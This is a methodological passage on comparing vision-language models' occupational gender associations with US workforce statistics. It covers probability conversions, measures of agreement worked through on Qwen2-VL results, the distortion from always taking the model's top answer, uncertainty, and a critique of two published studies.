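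Konavoor and colleagues write that the most gendered statements align with real-world imbalances in occupations, but they don't use any workforce data. Comparing the association they found with the workforce would require pairing every occupation in the test with the share of women who work in it. Occupations with weak scores must be included because a list of the most extreme statements can look right even if the model orders the remaining occupations badly. The comparison also needs a measure of agreement that can handle different units, because a score of −0.03 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of women.

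### Two directions of probability

Even when a model's score is a probability, it may be a different probability from the workforce share. The workforce share is P(woman | job), the probability that a worker in a given job is a woman. Tests that change the pictured person's gender measure something closer to P(job | woman), the probability that a woman has that job.

The percentage of an occupation's workers who are women can be very different from the percentage of employed women who work in that occupation. In the 2025 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, 20.3% of software developers are women, but only about 0.6% of employed women are software developers. The second number is small mainly because any single occupation employs a small part of the workforce. Comparing a model's P(job | woman) directly with women's share of an occupation would therefore make no sense.

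The two can be connected by comparing women with men. Let s be the workforce share, w women's share of all workers, and j the occupation's share of all workers. Women in the occupation make up s × j of the whole workforce, and dividing by w gives the proportion of employed women who have the job. The same steps work for men:

P(job | woman) = s × j ÷ w

P(job | man) = (1 − s) × j ÷ (1 − w)

Dividing the first line by the second removes j, so the size of the occupation no longer matters:

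P(job | woman) ÷ P(job | man) = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [(1 − w) ÷ w]

In 2025, w was 47.1%, so the last bracket is 0.529 ÷ 0.471 = 1.123. For software developers, the ratio is (0.203 ÷ 0.797) × 1.123 = 0.29. An employed woman is 0.29 times as likely as an employed man to be a software developer.

Calculating the ratio from direct counts gives the same result. Of the 2,254,000 software developers, about 458,000 are women and 1,796,000 are men. Those women are 0.59% of the 76.9 million employed women, and those men are 2.08% of the 86.6 million employed men. Dividing 0.59 by 2.08 gives about 0.29.

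The table below shows the result for six occupations.

| Occupation | Workforce share | Per 10,000 employed women | Per 10,000 employed men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction managers | 8.5% | 13 | 127 | 0.10 |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 59 | 208 | 0.29 |
| Chief executives | 33.0% | 77 | 139 | 0.55 |
| Purchasing managers | 46.8% | 14 | 14 | 0.99 |
| Food service managers | 48.8% | 74 | 69 | 1.07 |
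| Accountants and auditors | 59.1% | 136 | 83 | 1.62 |

Food service managers are the odd case because most of them are men, but an employed woman is slightly more likely than an employed man to be one. Women make up 47.1% of all workers, so the ratio is above 1 for any occupation where their share is higher than that, even if most of its workers are men.

That band is narrow compared with the survey's sampling error. Using the earlier rough constants for standard errors, the 90% interval for food service managers runs from about 46% to 51%. This includes both cut-offs, so the true share could be on either side of each. The "scientist" category that Marin-Llobet and colleagues use, at 49.4%, has the same problem. Its ratio is 1.10, so a test could count it as male or female depending on the direction of the probability.

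The two cut-offs can differ much more outside the workforce. Wang and Russakovsky found that 56% of the people pictured with ovens in COCO were men, so an older measure of bias treated ovens as linked with men. But men were about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so they were underrepresented in pictures with ovens. These figures imply that a picture of a man was only about half as likely as a picture of a woman to include an oven.

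### Why the direction matters for a model

A model's errors can go in opposite directions depending on whether it predicts gender from an object or the object from gender. Wang and Russakovsky examined an existing model's predictions for COCO pictures. Men appeared in 70% of the pictures with keyboards, but the model predicted a man in 78%, exaggerating the link. However, it detected keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. A single score combining the two errors would hide the fact that the exaggeration came from the gender predictions.

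They also trained models on pictures with the people masked. As the masks hid more of each person, exaggeration in the gender predictions rose from 0.027 to 0.049 on their scale, while exaggeration in the object predictions fell from 0.001 to −0.005. With less of the person visible, the model had to rely more on the surroundings to predict gender. Gender-ambiguous images of workers also make a model rely more on the surroundings, so a strong lean toward one gender on those images does not show that the model would treat visible men and women differently when asked about their jobs.

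The ratio in the conversion formula also appears in research on human stereotypes. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) defines how representative a trait is of a group as the trait's frequency in that group divided by its frequency in a comparison group. In this theory, the traits with the highest ratios come to mind first, and people overestimate how common they are. The paper gives the example of Florida, which people associate with the elderly. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, but the state differs most from the rest of the country in that age group.

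The same can happen with jobs. Only about 32 in every 10,000 employed women are human resources managers, but they are 4.4 times as likely as employed men to have that job. The job is representative of women in this sense. Bordalo and colleagues tested their theory with groups of objects and with political beliefs, so applying it to occupations here goes beyond what they tested.

### Putting a score on the right scale

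In a forced-choice test, the model is given the occupation of a gender-ambiguous worker and must choose a gender. The percentage of "female" answers is therefore on the same scale as women's share of the workforce in that occupation, although it can differ from the probability the model assigns to "female". The percentage of women in retrieval results for an occupation is also on this scale, but it partly depends on how many women and men are in the collection.

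Yes/no questions about pictures of women and men start from the gender, so their results need converting. Suppose a model's average probability of "yes" for an occupation is 0.30 for women and 0.40 for men. The ratio is 0.75, and the formula can be reversed to find the matching workforce share:

s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.75 × (0.471 ÷ 0.529) = 0.668

s = 0.668 ÷ 1.668 = 40%

The model's ratio equals the workforce ratio for an occupation with 40% women. This translation is rough, because agreeing that a job would suit someone is different from estimating the probability that they have it. Even if half of the test pictures show women, w should be 47.1%, because the aim is to compare the model with the actual workforce.

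The difference between the two probabilities, which these studies usually report, can't be converted in this way because it also depends on the size of the occupation. In the workforce table, the gap between men and women is roughly 150 per 10,000 for software developers and 110 for construction managers. Software development therefore looks more male, even though women's share of its workforce is more than twice as high. Studies that compare yes/no results with the workforce should publish the two averages as well as the difference.

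When a question offers only two jobs, as in the test by Xiao and colleagues, women's share of all workers does not affect the calculation. For example, women are 33.0% of chief executives and 79.6% of human resources managers. Among women in these two jobs, the odds of being a chief executive are 595,000 to 250,000, or 2.4. Among men they are 1,207,000 to 64,000, or about 19. The women's odds are about an eighth of the men's, and dividing the two jobs' values of s ÷ (1 − s) gives the same result, 0.493 ÷ 3.902 = 0.13. These odds apply when nothing but a person's gender is known. A picture that clearly shows the job is much better evidence, and gender should then have little effect on the answer.

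Cosine scores are not probabilities, and a cosine is the same in both directions. But the closeness test averages male and female faces separately, so adding more male faces doesn't by itself make a job score as more male. In this respect the test is more like the ratio than the workforce share. If the resemblance holds, a score of zero would correspond to an occupation with 47.1% women, and a female lean for food service managers would not be an error.

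The ratio and the workforce share rank occupations in the same order because, with w fixed, the ratio always rises as the workforce share rises. The choice between them matters for determining which gender the model leans towards, or how far its figure is from the workforce's.

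## Measures of agreement between model and workforce

Once the model's figure and the workforce share are on the same scale, a researcher has to decide what counts as agreement. A model can put occupations in roughly the right order and still give figures that are far too low for most of them. Some measures capture only the order and others only the level, so the same answers can look accurate or badly skewed depending on which measure a study reports.

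This section's example uses Qwen2-VL, a vision-language assistant from Alibaba and one of the four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested. They collected one forced-choice answer for each of 60 gender-ambiguous images per occupation. The table compares the percentage of "female" answers with the workforce shares listed in the paper, including the doubtful figures for florists and makeup artists. Ranks run from most male (1) to most female (15), and tied occupations each get the average of their ranks.

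| Occupation | Workforce share | Model says "female" | Gap (points) | Workforce rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 0% | −4.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0% | −5.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 37% | +30.0 | 3 | 11.5 |
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 0% | −7.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Chef | 26.4% | 0% | −26.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 12% | −37.4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Florist | 66.0% | 15% | −51.0 | 7 | 9 |
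| Waiter | 69.8% | 0% | −69.8 | 8 | 3 |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 37% | −47.9 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 2% | −84.4 | 10 | 6 |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 67% | −20.3 | 11 | 14 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | −80.0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 28% | −65.2 | 13 | 10 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | −37.1 | 14 | 13 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 88% | −10.0 | 15 | 15 |

In the formulas below, s is an occupation's workforce share and m is the model's percentage of "female" answers.

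### Directional agreement

The simplest measure counts the occupations where the model leans towards the majority gender:

directional agreement = occupations with m and s on the same side of 50% ÷ all occupations

Qwen2-VL scores 9 out of 15. It is right on all six majority-male jobs but only three of the nine majority-female ones (nurse, preschool teacher and makeup artist). A model that answered "female" for every image would get the same score, because nine of the jobs have a female majority.

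Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The model leans female in 3 jobs of 15 and the workforce in 9, so the expected agreement is (3/15 × 9/15) + (12/15 × 6/15) = 0.44. The observed agreement is 0.60, which gives:

kappa = (0.60 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.29

A model that always answers "female" gets a kappa of zero. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa depends heavily on how common each category is, and that values from different studies can't be compared reliably. Kappas from occupational studies with different job lists therefore shouldn't be compared.

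Directional agreement ignores the size of an error. The model's figures of 0% women among firefighters, against 5.1% in the workforce, and 12% among scientists, against 49.4%, both count as correct. Directional agreement also turns tiny differences into errors. The survey's margin of error for scientists includes 50%, and if women's true share were 51%, the model's score would drop to 8 out of 15 with the same answers.

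### Rank agreement

Spearman's correlation compares the two columns of ranks. If d is the difference between an occupation's ranks and n is the number of occupations, then without ties:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

The squared differences in the table add up to 175, so the formula gives 1 − 1,050 ÷ 3,360 = 0.69. Because some ranks are tied, the exact method is an ordinary correlation between the ranks, which gives 0.68. A value of 1 would mean the two orders are identical and 0 would mean they are unrelated, so a study could fairly report that the model tracks the workforce. Pilots account for 72 of the 175, and without them the correlation would be 0.82.

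Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of occupations. Fifteen occupations make 105 pairs. The model puts 74 of them in the same order as the workforce and 19 in the opposite order, and gives equal percentages to the other 12. The version that allows for ties, tau-b, is:

tau-b = (74 − 19) ÷ √(105 × 93) = 0.56

Here 105 is the number of job pairs that differ in the workforce data, and 93 is the number that differ in the model. Kendall's figure is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data, so Kendall's 0.56 does not indicate weaker agreement than Spearman's 0.68. Kendall's figure is also easier to interpret: when the model separates two jobs, their order matches the workforce data 80% of the time.

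Neither correlation depends on the overall level of the model's percentages. Dividing them all by ten would lower nurses to 6.7% and makeup artists to 8.8% but leave both correlations unchanged.

### Linear correlation and calibration

Pearson's correlation uses the percentages themselves. With s̄ and m̄ as the averages of the two columns:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Pearson's correlation for Qwen2-VL is 0.55, so a straight line accounts for about 30% of the variation between occupations. This measure is sensitive to how far apart the occupations' figures are, but it does not change if every model figure is halved or lowered by ten points.

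Calibration is how closely predicted levels match observed ones. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show why it matters using two models that predict heart disease. Both were about equally good at ranking patients by risk, but one overestimated the risk. At the same treatment cut-off, that model would have selected 206 men per 1,000, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

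The average gap is the mean of m − s. Qwen2-VL outputs "female" 23.9% of the time on average, and the mean workforce share is 58.3%, so the gap is −34.5 points. A study could use this gap to report that the model greatly understates the share of women, even though the same answers gave a Spearman correlation of 0.68.

Positive and negative errors can cancel in an average gap. Here, the overestimate for pilots partly offsets errors in the other direction. The mean absolute gap, 38.5 points, ignores the signs, but it can't replace the signed gap because it doesn't show which gender the model understates. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared a text-only model's stories about workers with the 2025 workforce shares and found a skew towards women in all but the most male-dominated jobs. A model with the opposite skew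 could have the same mean absolute gap.

Fitting a straight line shows how the gap changes with the workforce share:

m = intercept + slope × s

Perfect calibration would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Qwen2-VL has an intercept of −0.4 and a slope of 0.42. Its fitted line is close to correct for a job with no women, but reaches only about 41% for a job done entirely by women. On average, the shortfall grows with the share of women in the job.

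A study should state which variable it put on which axis, because the direction of the fit changes what the slope means. The line above fits m to s, so a slope below 1 means that the model's figures are too flat. Van Calster and colleagues fit outcomes to predictions, the reverse direction, where a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. Swapping the two columns here gives a slope of 0.73, so both slopes are below 1 and suggest opposite faults. This happens because the two slopes always multiply to r² (0.30 here), and scatter lowers both.

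Even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1, the model can make large errors on individual jobs. Librarians and maids have almost the same share of women in the workforce, but the model outputs "female" 37% of the time for one and 2% for the other. A scatter plot makes such errors visible, especially with a line for perfect agreement, as in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023).

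### Exaggeration and overall lean

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a widely used measure of exaggeration. They compared a model's predictions with its training data. If women are 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions, the model has amplified the link by 18 points. Replacing the training data with the workforce gives:

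exaggeration = average of (model's percentage for the job's majority gender − workforce percentage for that gender)

Chefs are 73.6% men and the model answers "male" every time, a difference of +26.4 points. Hairdressers are 92% women and the model answers "female" 12% of the time, a difference of −80 points. The average difference is +8.6 points for the majority-male jobs and −51.7 for the majority-female ones. The average over all 15 jobs, −27.6 points, hides this split and could suggest that the model plays down gender imbalances in both groups.

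Qwen2-VL exaggerates the workforce's gender majority in five of the 15 jobs (construction worker, firefighter, delivery driver, chef and scientist), understates it in four (pilot, nurse, preschool teacher and makeup artist), and reverses it in the other six.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, use three averages that separate a general lean from job-by-job stereotyping:

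- **Skew** is the percentage of "male" answers minus the percentage of "female" answers. For Qwen2-VL it is +52 points, and the same calculation on the workforce shares gives −17.
- **Stereotype** is the percentage for the job's majority gender minus the percentage for the other. It is 15 points for the model and 70 for the workforce.
- **Neutrality** is the size of the difference between the two percentages, whichever is larger. It is 70 points for both.

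The last result shows the weakness of measuring only distance from an even split. The model's answers are as lopsided as the workforce, but often in favour of the other gender. *Stereotype and Skew* (2021) gives a reason for keeping the first two measures apart: a model that classified every worker as a man would not be stereotyping particular professions, but it would still be heavily biased.

### The top-answer problem

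As the firefighter example showed, a model with accurate probabilities can still give the same answer every time. Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 66% for every picture of a florist, matching the share in the table. If it always outputs its most likely answer, it answers "female" all 60 times, which overstates women's share by 34 percentage points.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, give an early example from systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. In the workforce data they used, 38.5% of managers were women, but the three systems they tested predicted no female managers. They point out that a system that must choose one answer can turn a partial imbalance into a total one.

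Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, work out how much choosing the most likely category for each case distorts the totals when a model is calibrated. If the input carries no information about the answer, the most likely category gets every case, so its share is too high by 100% minus its true share. If the input settles the answer, there is no distortion. In between, the distortion can't exceed the average probability the model gives to wrong answers. Gender-ambiguous images are designed to carry almost no direct evidence of gender, which puts them near the worst case.

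Dong and colleagues also show how to separate the two sources of error. A commercial file that guessed voters' race undercounted African Americans in North Carolina by 28.2%. Poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this and taking the likeliest answer for the other 11.9. The same split works for an occupation:

gap = (average probability − workforce share) + (percentage of answers − average probability)

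A researcher can get the average probability by reading the model's probabilities for "male" and "female", rescaling them to add up to 100%, and averaging over the images. Another way is to draw answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, which works only at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words, and lower values push it towards the top answer. A model that gives "female" a probability of 66% would output it about 79% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 96% at 0.2.

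The next table shows how the problem affects each measure for an imaginary model. The model's probabilities equal the workforce share for every image, and it always gives its most likely answer.

| Measure | Qwen2-VL | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Spearman | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Kendall (tau-b) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Pearson | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Average gap | −34.5 points | +1.7 points |
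| Mean absolute gap | 38.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Slope (m on s) | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| Exaggeration | −27.6 points | +15.0 points |

The imaginary model appears to exaggerate by 15 points, so a positive exaggeration score from top answers is weak evidence about a model's probabilities.

Recording only a model's likeliest answer can't explain a "male" answer for a majority-female job. With two options, the likeliest answer for an image is "male" only when the model gives "female" a probability below 50%. A model that gave "female" a probability of 66% for every image of a florist would never answer "male".

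The same reasoning limits the average probability of "female". Each "female" answer implies a probability between 50% and 100%, and each "male" answer one between 0% and 50%. If f% of the images get "female", the average must lie between f/2 and (100 + f)/2 percent. For hairdressers, f is 12, so the average is between 6% and 56%, below the 92% share of women in the workforce. The workforce share falls outside the limits for all six reversed jobs. It falls inside them for the five exaggerated jobs, so their average probabilities could match the workforce exactly.

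The four jobs with a weak lean also fall outside the range, though nurses and makeup artists miss it by only about four points. The overall average of 23.9% is less informative because it is consistent with an average probability anywhere from 12% to 62%, which includes the workforce mean of 58.3%. The evidence that the probabilities themselves differ from the workforce figures comes from the individual jobs.

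Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't say whether the model gave its most likely answer or one sampled at random. If it sampled at a temperature of 1, the percentages estimate the probabilities directly, and the reversals hold in that case too.

### Uncertainty

Each percentage depends on which images the researchers happened to use. A 95% margin for a percentage p from N images is roughly:

1.96 × √[p × (100 − p) ÷ N]

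For a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 12.7 percentage points with 60 images and 9.8 points with 100, the latter being the figure given in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators. The 60% for preschool teachers therefore has a range of about 48% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the direction of the lean is uncertain. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues ran the test on 20 images per job for another experiment, librarians scored 50% and pilots 45%, compared with 37% for both in the main test. Differences of that size are unsurprising with so few images.

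The formula gives a margin of error of zero when all the answers are the same. An exact calculation for 0 out of 60 gives a range of 0% to 6%. That range includes the workforce shares for construction workers and firefighters, so the apparent exaggeration in those two jobs could be due to chance.

The choice of occupations adds far more uncertainty than the choice of images. With 15 jobs, a rough 95% interval for the Spearman correlation of 0.68 runs from 0.2 to 0.9. The interval for the average gap of −34.5 points is about −52 to −17 if the jobs are treated as a random sample, but only about two points either side if the jobs are treated as fixed and only the images vary. Adding more jobs would narrow the correlation's interval, while adding more images per job would change it little.

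The selection of jobs can also inflate a correlation. Eleven of the 15 have workforce shares below 10% or above 80%. A model that always answered with the majority gender in each job would give the same answers as the imaginary model above and get a Pearson correlation of 0.93. The statisticians Bland and Altman warned that a high correlation between two measurements may only show that the sample varies widely, as *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* recounts. A better test includes many jobs with workforce shares between 20% and 80%.

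Researchers should avoid choosing occupations based on the model's answers. Gadhia and colleagues used preliminary runs of their model to help select 15 occupations from 84 candidates. They also report that, before fine-tuning, the model's answers implied a higher share of women than the workforce has in nearly all 84, so the selection is unlikely to explain the direction of their result.

The bootstrap that Konavoor and colleagues applied to faces can also combine the uncertainty from occupations and images. Each round draws 15 occupations, then 60 images for each, and recalculates every measure. The draw should keep each occupation's workforce share with its images and treat occupations in the same BLS category as a group.

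Two models can be compared by using the same draws for both and taking the difference between their scores. The interval applies only to jobs and images like those in the test, with the same prompt. Lum and colleagues compared several text models and found that the least biased model on artificial tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased at writing stories or user profiles.

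### The minimum to report

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures of agreement, which should point in the same direction. For Qwen2-VL they don't, and a reader needs both the ordering and the level to see why. A comparison should report at least:

1. The workforce share, number of images and percentage of "female" answers for every occupation, with a scatter plot.
2. Directional agreement, separately for majority-male and majority-female jobs, with the score of a model that always gives the same answer. Jobs whose share is too close to 50% to call should be listed apart.
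3. One rank correlation.
4. The average gap with its sign, the mean absolute gap, and the slope and intercept, stating which variable was fitted to which.
5. The number of jobs where the model exaggerates, weakens or reverses the majority.
6. The method of choosing answers, including the temperature, and the average probability of "female" for each job if the model makes it available.
7. A 95% interval for each summary measure, from resampling both occupations and images.

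## Associations that follow the workforce

When vision-language assistants associate a job with women or men, the association usually matches the direction of the gender imbalance in the US workforce. The two largest studies to compare assistants with Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures both found this in 2024, using models from 2023 and 2024 that are now several generations old. Both also concluded that more capable models were more biased, but newer research only partly supports this conclusion.

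Contrastive encoders show a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier study of CLIP in which the jobs it linked with women had lower pay and more women in the workforce, while those it linked with men had higher median salaries.

### Forty occupations, one at a time

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, covers 22 open-source assistants. They range from 1 billion to 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The test worked as follows:

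1. The researchers took photographs of adults from four collections with gender labels. They asked another assistant, InternVL2-40B, whether each picture showed a recognisable job, and removed the picture if the probability of "yes" was above 25%.
2. They kept 5,000 pictures, half of women and half of men, in five sets of 1,000. Two of the sets came from the same collection, one with tight crops of faces and one with more background.
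3. For each of 40 occupations, they asked whether the job would suit the person, varying the wording and the order of the options.
4. They took the difference in the average probability of "yes" between men and women, and called it significant if chance would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time.

At this threshold of 0.001, forty tests of a model with no gender associations would give 0.04 false positives on average, so nearly all the significant results reflect real differences in how the models treated the two groups of pictures.

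Gender may not explain all of those differences. The filter agreed with GPT-4V on 90% of nearly 6,000 pictures, but it removes only pictures in which a job is visible. The researchers mention clothing as a possible problem. If more of the men wore suits, a model that linked suits with managers would appear to link men with managers.

The next table shows how many occupations had a significant difference in each series of models, and how well the differences followed the 2023 workforce shares. The correlations are Spearman's, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

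| Series | Occupations with a significant difference | Correlation with workforce |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | over 80% in three of the five models | above 0.7 |
| Bunny | 78% (8B) and 70% (4B) | above 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80% (Hermes-34B), 72% (Mistral-7B), lower in the two Vicuna models | high, except Vicuna-13B |
| MobileVLM-V2 | 55% (7B), below 40% in the others | moderate, except the smallest model |
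| LLaVA-1.5 | 53% (LLaVA-RLHF-13B), below 40% in the others | lower, but positive |

Of the other two models, Qwen-VL-Chat had a high correlation and Phi-3.5-Vision a moderate one. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.7 has a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.8, so small differences between series mean little. The choice of occupations is a strength of the study because 28 of the 40 have workforces that are between 20% and 80% women. The result therefore depends less on a few extreme jobs than it would in a test of firefighters and nurses.

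The five occupations that the models linked most strongly with men were construction worker, laborer, carpenter, "mechanician" and chief. The five they linked most strongly with women were hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary and receptionist. In all, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* lists 28 occupations that the models consistently linked with one gender. Sorting all 40 by the majority gender in the workforce gives these counts:

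| Workforce majority | Models lean male | Models lean female | No consistent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (22 occupations) | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Women (18 occupations) | 3 | 7 | 8 |

The models' gender associations match the workforce majority in 22 of the 28 occupations where they consistently lean toward one gender. They match it in 15 of the 22 male-majority occupations, but in only 7 of the 18 female-majority ones. Teachers, clerks, assistants and sewers are all more than 70% women under the study's matching of occupations to workforce data, but the models don't consistently lean toward either gender for any of them.

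### An unclear correlation

The paper describes the correlation it reports in two different ways. In the text, the correlation is between the percentage of women in each occupation and the difference in average "yes" probability. In the chart's caption, it is between that percentage and the number of image sets, from 0 to 5, in which the difference was significant.

These quantities can give different results. Suppose a model has a significant male lean for construction workers and a significant female lean for nurses in all five image sets. The count is 5 for both, although women are 4.5% of construction workers and 87.4% of nurses. A model that followed the workforce perfectly would have high counts at both ends and low counts in the middle, so the correlation could be close to zero.

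The caption may mean a signed count, positive for one gender and negative for the other. That would measure direction, but with only 11 possible values, many of the 40 occupations would tie. The text's version is more plausible, but the reported correlations have the opposite sign from what it implies. The paper subtracts the women's average from the men's, so the difference should fall as the percentage of women rises, and a model that follows the workforce should have a negative correlation. The reported values are positive, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign. Recalculating the correlations from their public code would settle the question.

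### Pairs of similar jobs

Xiao and colleagues tested more occupations, but with artificial pictures. They started with 248 BLS occupations and, after filtering the edited pictures, kept 5,924 pairs from 177 occupations. Each pair shows a worker as a man and as a woman.

Each question offers two jobs, one with a male majority in the workforce and one with a female majority. To find pairs that a model might confuse, the researchers used CLIP to measure how similar the jobs' names and pictures were. They kept the most similar pairs, with at most ten partners per job, which left 486 pairs and 34,581 questions.

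In the version that they compared with the workforce, the wording changes along with the picture. The model sees a man and the question "What is the male's occupation in this image?", then the edited picture and the same question about "the female". The bias for each job is the male-minus-female difference described earlier, and the score for a pair combines its two jobs:

pair bias = 0.5 × (bias of male-majority job − bias of female-majority job)

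The probabilities in this example are invented. For pictures of chief executives, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85 for men and 0.55 for women, so the job bias is 0.30. For executive secretaries, the probabilities are 0.42 for men and 0.80 for women, so the job bias is −0.38. The pair bias is 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.38) = 0.34, or 34 points. The assistant mPLUG-Owl2's real score for this pair is almost exactly the same.

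Changing the gender moved the probability of the correct job by 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist, the most extreme pair, and by 31 points for surgeon and surgical technologist. Most pairs scored far lower. The average was about 3 points across 15 open models and all versions of the test, and about 9 points across each model's 50 most biased pairs.

To compare the models with the workforce, the researchers averaged each job's bias over all the pairs it appears in, then correlated the result with the job's gender proportions. Across 14 models, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.68 and the mean Kendall correlation was 0.56. The researchers left out Kosmos-2, which did slightly worse than random guessing.

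Xiao and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, on ten of the most biased pairs. Gemini-Pro's bias was nearly three times GPT-4o's. The test covered only ten pairs, all of which stood out for their bias in other models, so it can't show how biased either model is in general or whether its associations follow the workforce. A revised version of the study, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in December 2025, covers 19 open models instead of 15. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

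### Pictures, words and the image encoder

Xiao and colleagues ran two other versions of the test to separate the effect of the picture from that of the wording. One changes the person in the picture but always asks about "the person's occupation". The other greys out the person and changes only the word "male" or "female" in the question. The average pair bias over the 15 models was 3.2 points when only the picture changed, 2.7 when only the word changed and 3.4 when both changed, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects.

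Models that linked a job with men in one version usually did so in the other. The average Pearson correlation between the two sets of job scores was 0.77. Xiao and colleagues attribute this agreement to the language model, which processes both kinds of input and produces the answer.

Across job pairs, an assistant's bias had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the bias of the image encoder inside it. However, this average includes assistants that could barely do the task. The correlation was zero for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was right 52% of the time, and 0.52 for InternLM-XComposer2, which was right 78% of the time. Across the seven assistants compared, the correlation with the encoder rose with accuracy (r = 0.94). The encoder may therefore matter more than the average suggests, at least in models that answer well.

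Newer evidence also suggests that models differ in which layers carry the gender effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces a model's activations layer by layer to measure how much of the effect passes through each part. The prompts ask whether the photo shows a man or woman with a given job. In LLaVA-1.5, the language layers carry most of the effect and the vision layers about 30%. In one LLaVA-NeXT model, the vision layers carry 44–48%. InternVL3.5 has the largest overall effect, but no single language layer accounts for more than 13.9% of it. The language-model explanation therefore fits the older assistants better than the newer ones.

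### The exceptions

"Cleaner" is the largest exception in the study of 40 occupations. The models associate it with men, which would match the workforce if they treated "cleaner" as "janitor". Image generators also associate the word with men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, only 8–20% of the cleaners they generated were women, a lower share than even among real janitors.

"Accountant" and "auditor" also leaned male, although women were 57% of that workforce. They share a BLS category, so they count as one exception. The models linked "cook", "attendant" and "salesperson" with women, although all three jobs have a male majority. Salespeople are hardly an exception, because 48.1% of them are women and the neutral point for this kind of test is about 47%.

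Xiao and colleagues found a similar exception in finance. Financial managers have a slight female majority in the workforce, and the benchmark pairs them with ten male-majority jobs. In eight of the ten pairs, InstructBLIP associated financial managers with men more strongly than it did the other job. The remaining two pairs were with industrial or engineering jobs. The model also associated financial analysts with men more strongly than it did four female-majority management jobs. The results for accountants, auditors and financial managers may therefore share a cause, an association between finance and men that is stronger than workforce numbers would suggest.

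The words "chief" and "ceo" are a different kind of exception because their associations differ even though they share a workforce figure. The study of 40 occupations matched both to chief executives, 30.6% of whom were women, but "chief" was among the five most male occupations and "ceo" had no consistent lean toward men or women. This may be because "chief" can also refer to police and fire chiefs.

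### From correlation to mirroring

The correlations in both studies support the claim that several models rank occupations by gender in roughly the same order as the workforce data. This claim is narrower than the studies' own description of the models as replicating or reflecting real-world imbalances.

The correlations don't measure how strong the associations are. Suppose a model's average probability of "yes" for "developer" is 0.40 for men and 0.38 for women. The ratio is 0.95, which by the earlier conversion matches an occupation with 46% women. Only about 20% of developers are women, but a model with associations this weak could still have a high correlation. The paper charts only the differences between the two averages, so readers can't check how strong the associations are.

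In the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, the ideal bias is zero for every pair because the picture already shows the job, so reproducing the workforce's proportions is not the right aim.

The choice of pairs may also raise the benchmark's correlations. A model might treat two jobs identically even though one has 48% women and the other 52%. The benchmark compares the first job only with female-majority jobs, which will tend to make it look male, and the second only with male-majority jobs, which will tend to make it look female. The pairing alone would then put the two jobs in the same order as the workforce data.

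Pairing jobs only with those of the opposite majority could raise the correlation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose workforce shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a model's leans have a correlation of 0.5 with them. Each job has about 5.5 partners (2 × 486 ÷ 177), and its score is its own lean minus the average lean of those partners. The expected correlation between scores and workforce shares is 0.46 if the partners are random and 0.67, close to the reported average of 0.68, if they all come from the opposite majority. The real pairs also had to be similar, so the calculation doesn't establish what the correlation would have been with different pairs. Still, a fair test would include pairs with the same majority, such as two male-majority jobs with 5% and 40% women.

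The study of 40 occupations avoids this problem because it examines each job separately. Its correlations above 0.7 are therefore the stronger evidence, if the description in the text is the right one.

The models with the fewest significant differences also had the lowest correlations with the workforce, and the researchers concluded that if a model is biased about occupations, its bias replicates real imbalances. Part of this pattern is statistical, because chance variation between pictures scrambles the order of a model's differences when they are tiny. If chance contributes as much variation as the real associations do, a true Pearson correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. A low correlation for LLaVA-1.5 may mean that its associations are too weak to measure well, rather than that they differ from the workforce.

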